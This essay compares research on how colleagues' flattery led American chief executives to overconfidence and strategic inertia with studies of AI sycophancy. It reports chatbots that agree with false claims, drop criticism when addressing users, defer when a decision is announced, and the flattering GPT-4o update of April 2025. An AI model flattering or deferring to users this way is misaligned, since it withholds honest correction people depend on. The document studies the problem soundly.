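# What Research on Flattered Executives Predicts About Sycophantic AI Advisors

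## Flattery of executives and sycophancy in AI

People who run large organisations hear a lot of praise and agreement from colleagues who stand to gain from their favour. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) linked such flattery of chief executives to overconfidence and to keeping a strategy after poor results. AI chatbots also tend to agree with their users and praise them, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Anyone can ask a chatbot for advice, so an effect once limited to a small class of leaders might now reach everybody. Does AI flattery cut ordinary users off from correction, and does it do more harm to powerful people who use AI to plan strategy?

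Suppose the chief executive of a retail chain has spent three years moving it upmarket, and sales have fallen each year. Her directors doubt the strategy, but she recommends people for seats on other companies' boards, so one director tells her that the strategy is brave and the market will catch up, and another nods along. Suppose also that the owner of a small shop wants to open a second one, and his plan assumes that every month's sales will match December's. He pastes the plan into a chatbot, which calls it ambitious and well structured and offers to draft a letter to the landlord.

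The executive and the shop owner both heard approval when they needed an objection. Unlike the chatbot, though, the directors could advance their careers by approving. The shop owner may also have an accountant, a bank and a spouse who will tell him no.

### Ingratiation and why it works

Much of the vocabulary for describing flattery of executives comes from the psychologist Edward Jones's 1964 book on ingratiation, which is behaviour meant to make another person like or favour you. Its core forms are flattery and opinion conformity. Flattery is praise that overstates what the speaker thinks or that the facts do not warrant. Opinion conformity is voicing more agreement with someone than you hold. Some researchers also count favours and self-promotion, but Park and colleagues leave these out, partly because Jones and his co-workers found that boasting did not make people liked.

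Whether an act counts as ingratiation depends on its motive. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car, but not otherwise. Jones thought people usually ingratiate themselves to get something, which is why the typical target has higher status than the person doing it. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing.

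Flattery does not require a lie. Jones's account of flattery, as summarised by Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, includes stressing a person's good qualities while leaving out the weak ones. Park and colleagues recorded an example in their interviews. A manager had told a chief executive that he did a nice job of leading his company through a rough patch. The manager said that industry conditions were improving at the same time and might have been the main reason for the recovery, "but I didn't mention that." Everything the manager told the chief executive may have been true, and the same would hold for a chatbot that listed only the strengths of the shop owner's plan.

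Flattery works through liking and reciprocity. People tend to like those who seem to think well of them and those who share their opinions, so praise and agreement both make the flatterer more likeable. Agreement is also an indirect compliment, since it implies that the other person's judgement is sound. Someone who has received a compliment also feels some pull to return the favour, perhaps with a recommendation or a vote.

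The best-known summary of the evidence is *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 69 studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effect varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, whether it was directed up, down or across a hierarchy, and whether the person judging was its target or a bystander. Gordon measured what the flatterer gains, but not whether the target ends up with worse judgement. Park and colleagues remarked that researchers had largely neglected flattery's effects on the target.

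Bystanders see through flattery more easily than its targets do. An onlooker notices that the flatterer depends on the other person and suspects a motive, while the target would rather believe the compliment. When the target does detect the motive, the flattery backfires. *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities* (Fisher, 1982), following a 1973 review by Jones and Camille Wortman, describes how a target might interpret a compliment. If the target thinks it is sincere, they like the speaker more. If the target concludes that the speaker says such things to everyone, the compliment has little effect.

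That last reading bears directly on chatbots, though what it implies for them is unclear. A user who assumes that a chatbot compliments everybody should discount what it says. But a chatbot lacks the usual warning sign of flattery, a visible stake in the shop owner's goodwill, so its praise can pass for a neutral assessment in a way that a subordinate's cannot.

### What counts as sycophancy in AI

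Sycophancy in AI is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise a user more than the evidence warrants. It differs from ingratiation mainly in that its definition covers the output and makes no claim about motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fragmented construct because researchers apply the word to agreement with false claims, to excessive praise and to withheld criticism.

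The simplest form of sycophancy is accepting a false claim. For example, a shop owner writes that the new street gets twice the foot traffic of the old one, and the chatbot bases a forecast on his number even though the figures he attached contradict it.

A model may also start out right and then give way when the user pushes back. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a verifiably wrong claim but accepts it after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model starts neutral and ends up endorsing the user's view as its own. The objection in that experiment was drawn at random from ten stock phrases, so a model that changed its answer had received no new argument.

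Other forms of sycophancy involve no disputed fact. A model can endorse something the user has done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A model can also overpraise the user's work, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that excessive praise is mostly aimed at what users have produced.

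*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement changes, from social sycophancy, where the model praises or validates the user but its judgement may not have changed. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", or desired self-image.

Li and colleagues based their experiment on Jones's theory and looked for a gap between private and public judgements. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 first evaluated each post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then received the same text as a message from the user. In one example, the writer had sat on a jury, recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for conviction. A model called the conduct highly unethical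 when it was asked about "the narrator". When it addressed the writer, it said that this must have been a surprising and intense experience, and noted more gently that jurors should be impartial.

Between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgements disappeared when the model responded to the person concerned. Judgements rarely became harsher. Dropping criticism in this way is the closest AI counterpart to the manager leaving out the state of the industry. However, the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post, so some of the criticism may have disappeared because nobody asked for it.

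### How training can reward agreement

If a chatbot lacks the kind of motive Jones described, something else must explain its agreeableness. The usual explanation is preference training, which trains a model to produce the answers that human raters or users prefer.

Developers start with a model trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. They then train it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

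The chatbot's tendency to agree starts at the comparison step. Suppose one answer edits the shop owner's plan and compliments it, and the other points out that December's takings will not last. If raters choose the complimentary answer slightly more often, for whatever reason, the reward model learns to associate agreement with quality. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as mistaking a confound for a feature. The last step then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

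*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, they picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. The figure is almost the same for votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but under 53% for Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

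Those numbers overstate the problem, because agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. The study concludes that its data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, however, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. That contrast is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. The preference for agreement seems to depend a great deal on who does the rating and what they think they are rating.

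Evidence from the training process is more favourable to the usual explanation. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested four families of open models whose developers publish versions from different points in training. In all four, training after the initial text-learning stage increased agreement with the user's stated preference. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 points before training on preference pairs and by 42 points after it.

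### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

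OpenAI's account of the cause fits the mechanism above. The company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement about the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements with it, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown.

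OpenAI's review process did not prevent the release. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Gordon had found ingratiation most effective at increasing liking, so asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

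Leading models have changed since then, though unevenly. Parikh gave 106 models, including releases from autumn 2026, 20 everyday choices between two defensible options. Many recent models agreed less often when the user obviously wanted confirmation. When the question "Is Luna the better choice?" became "Luna is the better choice, right?", agreement fell by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. But when the user announced a decision ("I've settled on Luna") before asking, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Neither option was wrong and the models could answer only yes or no, so this measures deference rather than error. Still, a shop owner is more likely to say he has decided to open a second shop than to ask for approval with "right?".

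Memory of the user also adds to sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### What "isolation" can mean

A person is epistemically isolated when they no longer receive, or no longer heed, the information and objections that would correct their errors. Discussions of isolated leaders tend to treat several conditions as one, though in practice they can occur separately.

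Flattery can give a chief executive an inflated view of herself, so that she rates her strategic judgement higher than her peers do. This can lead to isolation but isn't itself isolation, since she may still be hearing everything. Researchers detect the inflated view by comparing a person's self-ratings with other people's ratings of them.

An executive who is modest about her abilities can still decide badly if store managers hide falling sales from her. A shop owner has the same problem if the chatbot never mentions the seasonal takings and he asks nobody else. In both cases, the relevant measure is what information reaches the person.

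Someone can also receive good advice and ignore it. The accountant tells the shop owner plainly that the plan will fail, but the owner signs the lease because the chatbot has already told him the plan is sound. More information would not help him much. Researchers can detect this problem only by giving people advice and observing how much they change their minds. An experiment showing only that AI praise raises people's opinion of themselves does not establish that they have stopped listening to advice.

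### The dispute

Whether the findings on executives carry over to AI is open to dispute. The answer depends partly on whether talking to a chatbot drives people with opposite initial leanings further apart or brings them closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tests this narrower question with 30 decision tasks and makes no reference to executives. The study also surveyed 249 experts for their predictions.

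One view is that the findings about executives also apply to AI, because praise and agreement affect the listener's self-regard whatever their source. Another is that they mostly do not, because even an agreeable chatbot raises considerations the user had missed, which weakens the user's initial leanings. A third is that the outcome depends on the user's surroundings, and that AI flattery does serious damage mainly where no other person is willing or able to object.

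## What flattery did to chief executives

All three views start from a survey that Park and colleagues sent to American chief executives in January 2001 and followed up every year until 2007. They tracked colleagues' flattery of these executives and found that boards later dismissed some of those who received it.

### Counting exaggerated compliments

Park and colleagues wrote to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen public American companies with more than $100 million in sales. They left out anyone who had held the job for less than a year, since a newcomer may not yet think of the strategy as her own. Of these executives, 572 replied. The researchers analysed only the 451 who stayed at least three more years, long enough to see what happened afterwards, and whose outside directors returned enough questionnaires.

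They also wrote to 7,683 people who were in a position to flatter these executives, and 3,135 answered. The people they contacted were senior managers at the executive's own firm, outside directors from every board the executive sat on, and managers at other companies whom the executive had spoken to in the past year.

These colleagues reported their own insincerity by answering six questions about how many times in the past twelve months they had done a particular thing, such as complimenting the executive in a way that "slightly exaggerates" his or her insight on a strategic issue. On average, they had done that 3.64 times and had agreed 3.31 times with a strategic view they did not completely share. An executive with a dozen such colleagues would hear more than 40 exaggerated compliments a year.

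The executives reported how often the same colleagues had complimented them, and the two sets of counts agreed closely. The results were the same when the researchers used the executives' counts. Since executives can't tell which compliments the speaker exaggerated, the findings may apply to praise in general as much as to insincere praise. That makes them easier to apply to a chatbot, because no questionnaire can establish whether a chatbot is sincere.

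To measure overconfidence, Park et al. asked each executive to compare her strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Her colleagues rated her on the same scale. Her self-enhancement score was the gap between her own rating and the average of theirs. Executives generally rated themselves higher than their colleagues did.

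A weakness of this method is that the same colleagues supplied both the count of flattery and the ratings that the researchers subtracted. A colleague who thought poorly of an executive could have raised both the count and the result of the subtraction. The published correlations suggest this didn't happen much, because colleagues' opinions of an executive were almost unrelated to how much they flattered her (a correlation of −.03).

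The researchers measured strategic change by how much a company's spending on advertising, research, equipment and overheads changed over the next two years, along with its debt and the range of markets it sold in. The retail executive whose sales kept falling would score high if she halved the advertising budget and started selling groceries, and low if she carried on as before. The score doesn't measure whether a new strategy was any good. The researchers judged performance by share price, stock returns and profitability, each compared with the industry average.

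### From status to dismissal

Executives with higher social standing tended to receive more flattery. Park and colleagues measured standing by seats on corporate and charitable boards, elite degrees, membership of exclusive clubs and the quality of the firms on whose boards the executive sat. The correlation between standing and flattery was .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The relation was stronger when the executive's colleagues had low standing. These colleagues had more to gain from a powerful friend, and earlier research suggests that low-status people overestimate how much influence high-status people have.

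Executives who received more flattery also overrated themselves more. The correlation was .24, so differences in flattery account for only about 6% of the differences in how much executives overrated themselves. That is modest, but common for studies of this kind of behaviour. The correlation remained when the researchers controlled for narcissism and, among 313 of the executives, for how much they had overrated themselves a year earlier.

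Overconfident executives then changed strategy less, and the difference was larger when the company was doing badly. Park and colleagues suggest that an executive who is sure of her judgement tends to blame poor results on the industry, the economy or the managers who carried out her plan. If she also overrates her leadership, she expects to fix those problems without changing the plan. They also cite psychologists' finding that people's good opinion of themselves extends to things they associate with themselves, and nearly all the executives in the survey felt some ownership of their company's strategy.

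This explanation may be incomplete. The published correlation between flattery and strategic change was −.29. If flattery worked only by inflating executives' opinions of themselves, the correlation should be near −.06, the product of the correlation between flattery and self-enhancement and the one between self-enhancement and change. Errors in the self-ratings could explain part of the gap, and the simple correlations mix successful companies with failing ones. But flattery may also work more directly. A director who tells the retail executive that her strategy is brave may persuade her that it is right without making her any vainer. A chatbot that endorses the shop owner's plan could do the same, and a study that measured only his self-esteem would miss the effect.

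Companies that changed strategy less did worse against their competitors two years later, and boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executives of companies that did badly. Park and colleagues suggest that investors and journalists expect a leader to act when results are poor. If results stay bad after she changes the strategy, observers can blame something else, whereas the strategy is the obvious explanation if she keeps it.

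At companies whose performance was at least one standard deviation below average, an extra standard deviation of flattery raised a chief executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and roughly one person in six is at least that far above average. The 64% is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 such executives would otherwise have lost their jobs, about 16 would with the extra flattery.

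This became the study's best-known number, but writers often quote it without its condition. *Flattery* (Social Science Space, 2013), quoting a *Harvard Business Review* item, applies it to chief executives in general. *Warning to CEOs* (Boyer, 2012), a press release from Stern's business school, keeps the condition but reports a strong correlation between flattery and poor performance. The study's correlations between flattery and company performance range from .06 to −.17. Flattery had little direct relation to results, and the damage the researchers describe came through the failure to respond when results were already poor.

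### What flattered executives still heard

The most flattered executives received as much negative information as the others. Park's team asked executives how many times colleagues had given them negative information about the company's performance, the execution of its strategy, its competitors, its industry and the opinions of investors and other stakeholders. The colleagues answered the same questions, and their answers largely agreed with the executives'. The most flattered executives also received no more good news than the others, and they asked people outside their circle of friends for strategic advice about as often as the others did.

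So the executives in this study had the information but acted on it less. However, the counts record only how often someone delivered bad news, not how bluntly. A director who mentions falling sales and then adds that the whole industry is struggling has delivered bad news but has also supplied an excuse.

Most of the effect came from flattery by managers and directors at other companies. They did not report to the executive, but she could recommend them for board seats and other prestigious positions. For most executives, subordinates were only a small share of the people who might flatter them, and the effect remained when the researchers left subordinates out.

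Boyer misses this point. In the press release, Boyer describes subordinates praising their boss and reports that Stern advises asking colleagues who are not subordinates, but many of the flatterers in the survey were not subordinates. Stern put it better in an interview with Henretty, in *Mirror, mirror*, where he warned leaders against taking advice only from people "with whom they have a dependency relationship". His example was a president who consults former presidents, who know the job and need nothing from him. A chatbot also seems not to depend on the person it advises, but preference training can still make it agreeable.

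The harm in Park and colleagues' study was inertia, with flattered chief executives staying put when they should have moved. Narcissistic chief executives, by contrast, have a record of frequent and dramatic changes. The study did not find that flattery led executives to gamble on bold new ventures, which limits what it can predict about the shop owner, whose second shop would be a new venture. A closer parallel would be the same man a year later, asking the chatbot whether to keep the second shop open while it loses money.

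Park and colleagues also expect flattery to have the strongest effect on people who have no clear, objective measure of how well they are doing. Chief executives are often in that position. A good year may be due to the economy, a bad one may be a predecessor's fault, and high social standing may come from having attended the right university. When these signals conflict, for instance when a prominent executive's company is losing money, praise from colleagues can convince her that she is doing well. The researchers argue this but did not test it by comparing executives who had clear feedback with those who did not. If they are right, praise should have less effect on a chess player, whose rating falls when she loses, than on someone making a decision whose outcome will stay unclear for years.

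### Why executives believed the praise

Park and colleagues draw mainly on earlier persuasion research to explain why powerful people believe compliments even though they know that others want things from them. Most of that research was on people who do not run companies. It shows that people examine a message less critically when it reflects well on them, and that they search their memories for support. An executive who is told that she has great strategic judgement thinks of the acquisition that worked and the colleague who praised it, and the compliment starts to seem like a fair summary of the evidence.

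Flattery has more effect when it comes from someone seen as an expert. Chief executives regard other senior managers and directors as experts on strategy, and people check an expert's claims less carefully. The survey offers some support for this. Favourable press coverage also went with less strategic change, but the relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that executives respect journalists' opinions of strategy less than their peers'. If so, a chatbot's praise should matter more to people who think of it as an expert.

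Repetition adds to the effect. People scrutinise a claim less when they have already heard it from others, and they tend to assume that the opinions they have heard are typical. If ten colleagues each exaggerate slightly, the executive hears what sounds like a consensus, and none of the ten knows how much the others have exaggerated.

Stern and Westphal (2010) found in *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* that flattery was also more likely to lead to a seat on another company's board when it was subtle, largely because a flattered colleague recommended the flatterer. They interviewed 42 directors of large American firms to find tactics that the target would be unlikely to see as manipulative, then surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies. CBS News' *Want to Join a Corporate Board?* gives the sample as 134 chief executives and 765 board members.

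Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) lists seven of the tactics. A flatterer can disguise a compliment as a request for advice, as in "How were you able to close that deal so successfully?", or warn the person that the compliment may embarrass them. They can also praise the person to friends who will pass it on, or mention a church or political party that both belong to. Other tactics are to agree with the person's values before agreeing with their opinions, and to express agreement with the person to others in their circle.

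The remaining tactic is to argue a little before giving in. It is probably the hardest to detect, because people look for resistance when judging whether someone is being honest. A chatbot does much the same thing when it raises a mild objection to the shop owner's plan and then endorses it, whatever produced the objection.

Managers with a background in politics, law or sales were better at this, as were those from upper-class families. Kellogg Insight attributes this to practice, since flattery is a normal part of conversation in those settings. Park and colleagues found that, in the weaker half of the companies they surveyed, flattery was associated with even less strategic change when it was subtle.

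Some flatterers may come to believe what they say. In a later study by Westphal, *Psyched-up to Suck-up*, managers' liking and admiration for a high-status colleague rose sharply just before they met with that person, according to the University of Michigan. The colleagues then rated the managers as very likeable. This pattern suggests that sincere praise isn't necessarily accurate, since the admiration appeared when it was useful.

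Flattery can affect even people who see through it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this with a leaflet for a fictional department store that praised its readers' taste in clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery meant to sell them something. The researchers measured both their considered opinions and their quicker, less conscious ones, since people can hold both at the same time.

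In one experiment, people who had five seconds to answer each question rated the store more favourably than people who could take their time. In another, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. HKUST (2010), the university where Chan and Sengupta worked, reports that 54% of those who chose straight away took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. The explanation is that the pleasant impression remained after the reasons for discounting the leaflet had faded.

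To test how well that impression held up, a third experiment told participants that the store had high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered opinions fell, but their quick reactions stayed warm. The effect was smaller for people who had first written about a quality they valued in themselves, and larger for those who had written about something they wanted to change. The researchers concluded that flattery appeals to people's wish to feel good about themselves, which is weaker in those who already do.

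These experiments took place in conditions very different from a boardroom. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* mentions that one of them used 55 students, and the stakes were low, since only a coupon was involved. The experiments also measured what people thought of the flatterer, whereas Park and colleagues were interested in what people thought of themselves. But the leaflet's flattery worked even though every reader got the same words. That is a reason to doubt that users will discount a chatbot's praise just because it compliments everybody.

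### Sceptical onlookers and resentful flatterers

Flattery can also make the people around a leader respect her less. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) ran seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, to test how people judge a leader who does a favour for a flatterer. Observers often concluded that the leader had fallen for the flattery. They then thought her less competent, felt less committed to her and considered the whole organisation less fair.

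An observer who spots the flatterer's motive assumes that any sensible leader would spot it too. If the leader grants the favour anyway, the observer judges him naive, though the leader may have recognised the motive. The favour also hurts observers who wanted the same thing and did not flatter anyone. Granting it had mixed effects on how warm the leader seemed, and a leader whom people did not yet know could even seem kinder for it.

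Leaders have some reason to avoid being seen falling for flattery, because people who lose respect for them can make their work harder. A person who follows a chatbot's flattering advice at home usually has no audience, so they won't see anyone's disapproval.

Flatterers can turn against the leader. Keeves, Westphal and McDonald (2017), in *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife*, surveyed chief executives, top managers and journalists, and found that managers who flattered the chief executive tended to resent him or her. In LSE Business Review, the researchers argue that flattering someone damages managers' self-respect, and that they blame the chief executive for this. They reason that exaggerated praise is a kind of deceit and an act of submission, and that most people would like to succeed through talent or hard work.

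Some of these managers acted on their resentment by criticizing the chief executive to journalists. Journalists rarely name such sources, so the chief executive had little chance of finding out who was responsible and no reason to suspect people who were pleasant in person. Resentment was especially likely when the chief executive was a woman or belonged to a racial minority. The researchers warn that a leader may overestimate her support among managers who agree with her strategy to her face and then suddenly call for her replacement.

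The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Quartz reports that the survey covered 3,895 pairs of chief executives and managers, and that resentment rose by 1.5 to 2 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of flattery. That is close to the largest effect such a scale allows and would require flattery to predict resentment almost perfectly, so the article probably misreported the units. It also reports that the rise in resentment nearly doubled managers' criticism of their chief executives to journalists.

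The resentment that executives face has no obvious counterpart in AI. A chatbot that praises the shop owner's plan will not criticize him to the local paper. But resentful managers do sometimes expose a leader's errors, even if they do it for bad reasons.

### How far to trust the survey

Executives are busy and get many questionnaires, so a low response rate is the first concern in a survey like this. Park and colleagues heard from 42% of the chief executives they wrote to, after getting an endorsement from a well-known executive and sending two more rounds of questionnaires to people who had not answered. *What (Not) to Expect When Surveying Executives* (Cycyota and Harrison, 2006) found an average response rate of 32% in surveys of top managers, and a downward trend. *Surveying the Upper Echelons* (Borgholthaus, Bourgoin and colleagues, 2026) repeated that work on later studies and found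 that rates have largely stabilised since.

The 42% response rate is above the 35.7% average for surveys of organisations that Baruch and Holtom report in *Survey response rate levels and trends in organizational research*, but well within the normal range, given the standard deviation of 18.8 points. More than half of the executives still did not reply. Park and colleagues used a standard statistical correction for this and got very similar results, but no correction can show what the missing executives would have said about their own judgement.

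Cause and effect are a bigger problem, because nobody assigned flattery to some executives and withheld it from others. An executive who is already sure of herself may attract flatterers or seek them out. Park and colleagues allowed for narcissism and earlier self-enhancement. They also checked whether high-status executives chose to spend more time with low-status colleagues, who flatter most, and found that they did not. They measured strategic change after flattery, so they know which came first. The order is less certain for flattery and overconfidence, since executives rated themselves in the same survey that asked about the previous year's compliments. Something the researchers didn't measure, such as charm, could also produce both flattery and overconfidence.

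Park and colleagues tested their predictions with one-tailed tests, which consider only effects in the expected direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. This matters little for the main links, whose test statistics were between about 8 and 9.5 in size, when a stricter two-tailed test requires roughly 2. The complete path from flattery to dismissal, which produced the famous 64% figure, had a test statistic of 2.24, so it also passes the stricter test, but only narrowly.

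In the article's table of correlations, flattery and overconfidence have a plain correlation of .24 among 451 people, which gives a test statistic of about 5.2. That is well below the 9.5 from the full statistical model, but the link still looks solid. The claim that overconfidence matters more when performance is low is harder to check, because the table has no entry for the two in combination.

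Gaps like that are common in this field. Bergh, Sharp and colleagues (2017), in *Is there a credibility crisis in strategic management research?*, tried to reproduce the results of 88 articles from the *Strategic Management Journal* using the articles' own figures. About 70% of the articles did not report enough to allow this. Of the studies they could retest, about 30% had reported a significant finding that was not significant in the retest. The survey of flattered executives appeared in a different journal, *Administrative Science Quarterly*, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how cautiously to read it.

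The research on corporate flattery also comes from a small group of people. James Westphal co-wrote the survey of flattered executives, the study of subtle tactics and the study of resentment, and some of the questionnaires share their wording. The findings are consistent with one another, but any flaw in the shared method would affect them all. To test the chain from flattery to dismissal properly, another team would need to study different executives using its own questions.

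It would also help if some of those executives worked outside the United States, because Park and colleagues surveyed only American companies, and psychologists disagree about whether people overrate themselves as much in countries such as China and Japan. Some researchers think people there do it less, while others think they overrate different qualities. If they do overrate different qualities, a flatterer in Tokyo might praise a chief executive's gift for building consensus rather than her strategic judgement.

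## How leaders lose honest advice

A chief executive can lose honest advice even if nobody flatters her. The people who know about a problem may not tell her, or they may tell her and fail to change her mind. Park and colleagues found that flattered executives heard as much bad news as other executives, but their survey did not include people such as shop managers, whose bad news must pass through several layers of management to reach the top.

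### Why employees keep quiet

Organizational silence occurs when employees across an organization withhold information about possible problems. Morrison and Milliken (2000) introduced the term in *Organizational silence* to describe something whole organizations do, not just timid individuals. In their model, employees talk to one another, see what happens to people who complain, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They expected silence to be most widespread where a few people at the top make the decisions and where managers differ demographically from their staff.

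Psychologists have found that people are reluctant to deliver bad news to anyone, which Rosen and Tesser named the "mum effect" in 1970. People seem even more reluctant when the listener outranks them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when talking to their superiors. Subordinates appear to do this most when they want promotion and don't trust the boss, though the evidence is inconsistent.

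Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 part-time MBA students with full-time jobs in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries to find out what people keep quiet about. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. Fifteen had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. Fourteen had said nothing about how the organisation worked or performed, or about an idea for improving it. Nine had hidden their disagreement with a policy or decision.

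The figure of 34 out of 40 includes anyone who had even one incident, so it is perhaps more surprising that six people had never had one. The interviewees' answers to a more general question are a better guide. About half usually felt comfortable raising concerns with those above them, about a quarter felt comfortable only with certain people or on certain subjects, and 23% said they did not feel comfortable. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

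Interviewees cited fear of dismissal less often than worries about their reputation or relationships as a reason for staying silent. Twelve of the 40 worried about being labeled a "troublemaker", "complainer" or something similar, and eleven about damaging a relationship. Ten thought that speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared retaliation, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight did not want to upset or embarrass someone else.

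Milliken and colleagues explain why people are so afraid of being labeled troublemakers. Coworkers trust a known troublemaker less, so they leave him out of discussions and stop cooperating with him. Most jobs depend on other people's help, so his work gets worse, which seems to confirm the label. If this is right, a boss who promises never to punish dissent removes only part of the risk, because coworkers can also label someone a troublemaker.

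Interviewees also learned from what happened to others. One woman at a financial firm did not raise a complaint because she knew a colleague had taken the same one to the boss and been told "you got what you deserved." A man at an investment bank said staff could praise the people in charge as much as they liked, but "you can never say anything negative." His firm seems to have encouraged both flattery and silence, though a company can have either without the other.

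The sample was small and fairly young, and the students volunteered after hearing that the study was about speaking up at work. Thirteen of them gave their inexperience or junior position as a reason for keeping quiet, so senior managers may be more outspoken. But the researchers point out that MBA students probably like to see themselves as people who speak up, which would lead them to under-report their silences.

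Small omissions add up in a tall hierarchy. Suppose four levels of management separate a shop from the chief executive, and managers at each level pass on three-quarters of the problems they hear about. The chief executive then learns of less than a third of the problems, although no single manager has hidden very much. Managers pass on good news more readily, so her picture is too rosy as well as incomplete.

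### Directors who think they are alone

Outside directors have less to fear than employees do, because they do not work for the chief executive and questioning her strategy is part of their job. Yet the boards of struggling companies can also stay silent. In *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005), James Westphal and Michael Bednar offered pluralistic ignorance as an explanation. It occurs when many members of a group privately hold the same view but each believes that the others do not.

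Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors of American companies. When a company performed poorly, its directors tended to underestimate how far their fellow directors shared their concerns about the strategy. This made them less likely to voice those concerns in meetings, which made the company more likely to keep the strategy.

Suppose six of the retail company's eight outside directors doubt that moving upmarket will ever work. Each sees calm faces around the table and concludes that the others are satisfied. Each keeps a calm face too, which misleads the other five. The chief executive leaves the meeting believing that the board supports her, although none of the six has lied or flattered anyone.

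In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 26 of the 34 employees who had kept quiet about a problem believed that other employees knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it. Directors might speak up if they found out what the others thought, but these employees kept quiet despite that belief, because they were afraid of the consequences or expected nothing to change.

### Asking friends

Leaders also cut themselves off from honest advice through their choice of advisors. *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (McDonald and Westphal, 2003) examined where chief executives sought advice outside their own companies. When company performance was poor, they turned more to executives who were their friends or had similar backgrounds, and less to acquaintances and people unlike themselves. Companies whose chief executives did this also tended to change strategy less.

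A friend may give the retail executive his honest opinion and still be little help. If he has spent his career in her industry, he probably shares her assumptions about what customers want, so his agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An acquaintance from another industry would be more likely to question those assumptions.

Like the survey of flattered executives, this study cannot fully separate cause from effect. Acquaintances may avoid an executive whose company is in trouble, leaving her with only her friends to ask. Westphal also co-wrote both studies, so they are not independent support for his work on flattery. Reliance on friends seems to be a separate problem from flattery, because flattered executives in the later survey still consulted people who were not their friends.

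### Prendergast's theory of yes-men

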